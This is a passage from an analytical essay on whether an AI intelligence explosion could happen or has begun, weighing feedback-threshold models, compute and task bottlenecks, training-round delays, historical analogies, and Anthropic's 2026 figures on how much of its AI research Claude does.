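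Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. They add up the effects of a 1% improvement in software on the speed of further improvement. The direct effect is that earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The effect through AI is that better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the total is more than 1%. When AI does all the research and *L* equals *A*, the direct effect is φ and the effect through AI is λ, so the threshold is the same as before.

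They compare the condition with data using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's overall ability. They calculate that the condition holds only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents came out. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15% gain to four times.

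The feedback is still too weak by this estimate, although the paper calls the calculation tentative and says the figure has been rising. This is compatible with an *r* above 1, because Ho and Whitfill's figures assume that AI does all the research, whereas the 9% describes AI that does only some of it. If both are right, the threshold lies somewhere between today's level of automation and full automation.

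### Could a shortage of computers stop it?

In the model, AI researchers can multiply without needing more computers for their experiments. But testing a new training method usually requires training an AI system with it, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same computers.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce holds back the whole. A standard formula that gives the two equal weight is

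research output = (½·*C*^ρ + ½·*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and *C* is computing power. With *C* fixed at 1, extra labour has these effects:

| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 (substitutes) | Output if σ = 0.5 (complements) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 2.0 |

If the two are complements to this degree, unlimited AI labour can at most double the pace of research. Research would speed up once, with no explosion unless the supply of computers also grew.

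Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power appeared to be substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounted for how large the best AI models had become.

The same data could support both answers, depending on whether small experiments are informative. Suppose a company's computing power grows tenfold and its biggest model needs ten times as much as before. The company can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more full-sized ones. It therefore has far more of what it needs for research if small experiments are informative, but no more than before if only full-sized ones are.

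The dispute is partly about how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They accept that the limited data seem to rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve how well they do this.

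Yudkowsky made a related point in 2013. A pile of uranium won't push out a cadmium rod that has been inserted into it, but an intelligent system that runs short of something will look for a way around the shortage. Millions of AI researchers with too few computers would have a strong reason to invent experiments that need less computing power. This is a reason not to treat today's σ as fixed, but those experiments might not be good enough.

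Tasks that AI can't do are another possible bottleneck. Thorstad cites Philippe Aghion and colleagues for the arithmetic. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the process is only ten times as fast. An explosion therefore requires the remaining part to keep shrinking.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which better technology makes each AI researcher cheaper to run and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share shrinks by 0.5% for every 1% improvement in technology, a hundredfold improvement cuts it from 10% to 1%, and by Aghion's arithmetic the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times. If the share doesn't shrink, the maximum stays at 10 times however efficient the software becomes. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Chan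 and colleagues say there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't settle that dispute.

### How long does one round of improvement take?

A process can cross the threshold and still grow slowly. The reaction in Fermi's pile took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. For the neutrons released immediately, *k* was only 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't sustain itself without the late ones. Yudkowsky notes that if *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

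AI research also has delays. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each round takes three months and makes the next system 1% better than the last, ability grows exponentially but takes over 17 years to double. With three-day rounds, it would double in about seven months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore models the delay between an improvement and its effect on research separately from the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of progress.

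According to Forethought's analysis, such delays also prevent growth from reaching infinity unless the time each round takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Feedback is instantaneous in the equation above, but in reality a new system has to exist before it can help to build its successor. Suppose that each generation takes a year and adds the square of its predecessor's ability. Starting from 1, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount, whereas the corresponding equation with instantaneous feedback reaches infinity after one year.

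A sequence that goes from 1 to 3.3 million in five years would still ordinarily count as an explosion. Forethought's result matters more for what happens later. It suggests that growth would speed up while AI was shortening each round, become a fast but steady exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and then level off. Even if the shape of the curve never changed, AI that made research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

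The analysis shares another limitation with Chan and colleagues' account of *r*. In both, *A* can stand for efficiency, so that as *A* grows, the same computers run more and more AI researchers of the same quality. Forethought calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. It might well lead to greater intelligence, since some of those researchers could work on making AI smarter, but more researchers of the same intelligence wouldn't in themselves be what Chalmers means by AI++.

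### What the threshold answer costs

The answer to Felten works because we can't infer one crucial number from the past. For the same reason, someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can't infer it from the story of machines that design machines. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from such machines, and reply that it may not if discoveries get harder or the loop runs short of something it needs.

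Chalmers' proportionality thesis also depends on the values of λ and φ. If each generation takes the same time, the research model gives equal percentage gains only when λ + φ is exactly 1, and shrinking ones when the sum is lower. The thesis is therefore a claim about which side of that threshold AI research is on, and we can't establish it by reflecting on what a designer is.

This weakens Chalmers's argument less than Good's. If *A* measures intelligence and AI++ is a hundredfold improvement, the explosive case in the table reaches AI++ in 60 years, the case below the threshold in about 117, and even human researchers in 360. With constants like these, AI could reach AI++ "within centuries" without runaway growth. But 117 years isn't "soon after" AI+, or the sudden event that most people mean by a singularity.

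Measuring the feedback may not settle the matter either. With φ at 0.5, the model reaches infinity in 100 years if λ is 0.7, but never does if λ is 0.4, and nobody can yet measure λ that precisely. Forethought adds that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later. Feedback above the threshold this year would therefore be only limited evidence for an explosion.

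Better measurements would still help, and AI companies have most of the data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI. Forethought would also have them report how long each round of training takes. Chan and colleagues report that some companies voluntarily publish such figures, but that coverage is patchy.

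## Has an intelligence explosion already begun?

The objection that an explosion should already have happened works only if none has. Most people on both sides assume this, but some writers disagree. They date the explosion to the nineteenth century, find it in the chip industry, or point to the work AI now does inside AI companies.

"An intelligence explosion has already begun" could mean any of these:

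- AI++ exists, so there is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse.
- AI helps people to improve AI, but too weakly to keep progress accelerating unless people also keep adding researchers, chips and money.
- AI improves AI so strongly that progress would keep accelerating even if people stopped adding anything.

Only the claim that AI++ exists is clearly false, at least on Earth (Prinz's simulators would be somewhere else). Anthropic has a commercial reason to praise its Claude AI systems, yet its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue in research and engineering. AI++ is supposed to surpass people as Einstein surpasses mice, and mice aren't better than Einstein at any part of physics.

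Disputes about the other two claims are often about what words mean. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list people who use the term "recursive self-improvement" as soon as AI contributes anything to better AI. Others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether an acceleration would sustain itself, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. Chalmers requires much less, since AI++ is a finite level of intelligence.

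### Was it the industrial revolution?

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) wrote that the singularity has happened, that "we call it 'the industrial revolution'", and that it was over by the end of 1918. He says it had the features people expect of a singularity: technology that grows exponentially and unpredictably, a disorienting change in human life, the end of old limits of space and time, the fusion of people with machines, and vast, inhuman systems that process information, which he identifies with markets and bureaucracies. He calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economist Brad DeLong has taken it up in writing about economic history.

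The science fiction writer Terry Bisson made a similar case by describing his mother's life. When she was born, the nearest city was thirty miles away, an overnight trip by steamboat. Two weeks before she died, her daughter called her from Thailand. Bisson thinks that change has been slowing down since then, and that computers only store our memories and do our sums. He says they will never tell us anything we haven't told them to. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, is a counterexample to that claim.

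Life did change as much as Shalizi and Bisson say. But Chalmers' argument is about intelligence, and Shalizi himself writes that his markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The industrial revolution also had feedback loops. For example, steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal for steam engines, which led to more coal and more engines without producing better engineers.

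The essay *The Singularity is Here* makes the redefinition explicit by claiming that the singularity began with the industrial revolution "if you remove artificial intelligence from the definition". Artificial intelligence is an essential part of the predicted event, so this claim doesn't show that the event has begun.

Whether the industrial revolution counts as a singularity also depends on the definition. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no past transition was "a strict singularity", because new norms and institutions eventually brought each one under control. Shalizi judges by how much changed, and Makrehchi by whether people regained control. Neither considers whether an intelligent system used its intelligence to create a more intelligent one, so their answers don't support either Chalmers or his critics.

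Even if we call the industrial revolution a singularity, as Shalizi does, another could follow it. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that if economic history is a series of separate growth periods, as Hanson thinks, we might expect another period, which could have much faster growth.

### Is the chip industry an explosion?

Some people on internet forums argue instead that the loop in which computers help companies design better computers is already an intelligence explosion. Over the years, machines have taken over more of the work. On this view, people overlook the explosion because they stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it.

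This loop is much closer to the one Good described than the loop between steam engines and coal was. But people still supply much of the effort that keeps it going, so calling it an explosion means using the word for feedback of any strength.

Some who make this claim also make the mistake of inferring that removing people from the process completely would bring only limited gains, because machines already do most of the work. Suppose a chip takes two years to design, and computers do 99% of the calculations in a few hours. The rest of the time is spent waiting for people to make decisions. Machines that made those decisions equally well could cut the two years to hours, even though they would take over only 1% of the calculations.

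### What Anthropic reports about Claude

By 2026, AI was doing a large part of the work of AI research in at least one leading company. Almost all the evidence comes from the company itself. These are some of the figures that Anthropic published in June:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Main caveat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines of code, not their value |
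| Code added per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times that level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity |
| Researchers' output with Claude, compared with no AI | None given | 4 times as much in March 2026 | Median guess of 130 employees, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high |
| How much faster Claude makes a program that trains a small AI model | 3 times in May 2025 | 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original program is |

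The speed-up of the small training program is the most objective of these, because anyone with the program can time it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic sets the goal and the test in advance, so the result doesn't show that Claude can decide what is worth improving. Anthropic also warns that real training runs wouldn't become 52 times faster.

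In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the more open-ended task of finding out how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model's score should fall between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would get if it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between those two scores in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing.

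The agents proposed and ran every experiment themselves, which makes this the closest example in the June figures to Good's machine that designs machines. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. That failure matters because a loop of self-improvement needs discoveries that make the next full-sized model better, and a result on a small model can't do that by itself.

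Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher was about to go in an unhelpful direction. It then asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher did. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

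These were moments when the researcher was making a mistake. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was a strong one, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If researchers make a mistake in one moment out of ten and a strong move in the rest, a model that does better 64% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second will beat them about 24% of the time overall. The improvement since November is evidence that Claude's judgment is getting better, but the 64% figure doesn't measure how often it beats a researcher in ordinary work.

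### Who leads the research?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

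*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced the figures. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Claude was therefore grading its own contribution. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't yet check them. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key measurements.

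The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also overstate how much Claude improved, because the index works like a pass rate. If the pass mark is 50 and every student in a class improves from 48 to 52, the pass rate goes from zero to 100%, although each student gained only four points. Similarly, a small improvement in Claude could move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

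The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. If the remaining work also took half as long, research would be about 2.7 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this kind of bottleneck, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

### Would progress accelerate by itself?

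All this shows that AI helps improve AI, but not that it helps enough to sustain an acceleration. The most careful public estimate is still from Cunningham and colleagues, who put the gain in research productivity at 9% for each point on Epoch's index, below the 15% threshold.

The 9% comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff believe, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the power 16 is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

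Even 9% is probably too high as an average. If the true gain is twofold, the average is about 4% per point. Engineers working four times as fast also don't make research as a whole four times as fast, because research needs experiments too.

But an average can hide a recent change. If AI brought no benefit over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the feedback would have been 19% per point by the end, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, so their estimate is better evidence about 2025 than about late 2026. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

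AI is improving faster than it used to, but an intelligence explosion is only one possible reason. According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI can complete now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch's index began to rise faster in early 2024. Claude was then writing at most a few percent of Anthropic's code, so AI programmers can't have caused much of that speed-up. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive since then, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

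It is hard to tell whether AI is speeding up its own progress because AI companies also keep adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading companies has doubled or tripled each year and that the world's supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Fermi could tell that his reactor had passed the threshold because the reaction kept growing while he left the control rod in place. Nobody has held the number of researchers and chips constant to see whether AI progress would keep accelerating.

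A slowdown agreed between companies, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called for, wouldn't be a clean test either, because it would limit the work done by AI along with everything else. For now, people can only estimate each part of the feedback and multiply the results. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

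Company spending is ambiguous evidence about whether an intelligence explosion has begun. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently finds them useful, but the significance of the rise depends on the starting share, since a hundredfold increase could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

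### The case that nothing has begun

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that there are "exactly zero instances" on record of the process Good described. He writes that experiments in self-improvement have produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off. He adds that people, not AI systems, came up with every major advance between 2023 and 2025.

He also argues that if an explosion is under way, each improvement should take less effort than the last. Yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence against an explosion. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit. Rising effort is also compatible with an explosion if AI supplies the extra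 effort.

In 2025, though, people and investors supplied most of it, so El Louadi's broader conclusion was reasonable at the time. His point about major advances is still the strongest. Anthropic replies that such advances come years apart, and that most progress consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal without having a revolutionary idea. But it could also use up the improvements that the current approach allows, then have to wait for a person to think of a new approach.

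Even people at Anthropic don't claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement. The company defines it as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and says "We are not there yet". In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the June article, put the chance of a system that could do this by the end of 2028 at 60%.

### An acceleration that runs out

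If the feedback does pass the threshold, progress would accelerate without extra help, but perhaps not for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI training than others, which could cause what they call a growth spurt.

For example, suppose that training has two stages, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. It cuts that stage to 25 units, then to 5, then to almost nothing. The total falls from 100 to 75, to 55 and then to just over 50. However much AI improves that stage, training can never become more than twice as efficient. An observer who measured the feedback early on might still conclude that an explosion had begun.

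A lack of chips could end an acceleration too. Many past improvements in training methods have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is the capability of the AI, *A* is the quality of the methods, *T* is the computing power used in training, and "min" means whichever of the two is smaller. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 then has no effect until someone builds more computers. Real progress is less restricted than this, but if it is partly like this, brilliant AI researchers in a data centre of fixed size would discover methods they couldn't use.

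The AI might also improve only at a narrow range of tasks. A loop needs AI that gets better at AI research, but it needn't get better at medicine or politics. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near future a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones, particularly in tasks such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that AI companies have shifted from pursuing general intelligence to focusing more narrowly on coding and AI research. He doubts that automating this research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, because getting good at solving problems requires access to them, and most problems are outside the data centre. However, a system that excelled at AI research might invent ways to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field,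 and Chalmers' argument depends on something like this happening.

### What this does to the objection

The chain in Chalmers' argument starts only when people have built a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is doubtful that a machine that still needs people to choose its research problems qualifies, so the argument does not seem to imply that AI++ already exists, which would refute it.

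A critic can't treat the claim that AI is already improving AI as absurd, because it is true. But a defender can't use this weak loop to accept the conclusion that critics do consider absurd, that an intelligence explosion has already happened. Suppose a critic says that by Chalmers' reasoning an explosion should already have happened, and a defender replies that it has, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The critic was talking about superintelligence, while the defender is talking about the weak loop, which could continue for centuries without producing superintelligence.

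A critic has weaker grounds for dismissing the idea that a self-sustaining loop is already running, because the best published estimate is rough and covers a period that has ended. If better measurements showed that the feedback passed the threshold in 2026, "it has already begun" would be true, and the objection depends on its being false. Such a finding wouldn't show that Chalmers' premises are right or explain why no explosion had begun by 2012, when Prinz wrote.

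The obvious explanation is that AI did almost none of the research in 2012, so a starting condition for an intelligence explosion was missing. Anthropic's figures suggest that this condition went from almost entirely unmet to partly met within about eighteen months. They don't show how long it will take to be fully met, and by Anthropic's own count Claude does none of the work entirely without people.
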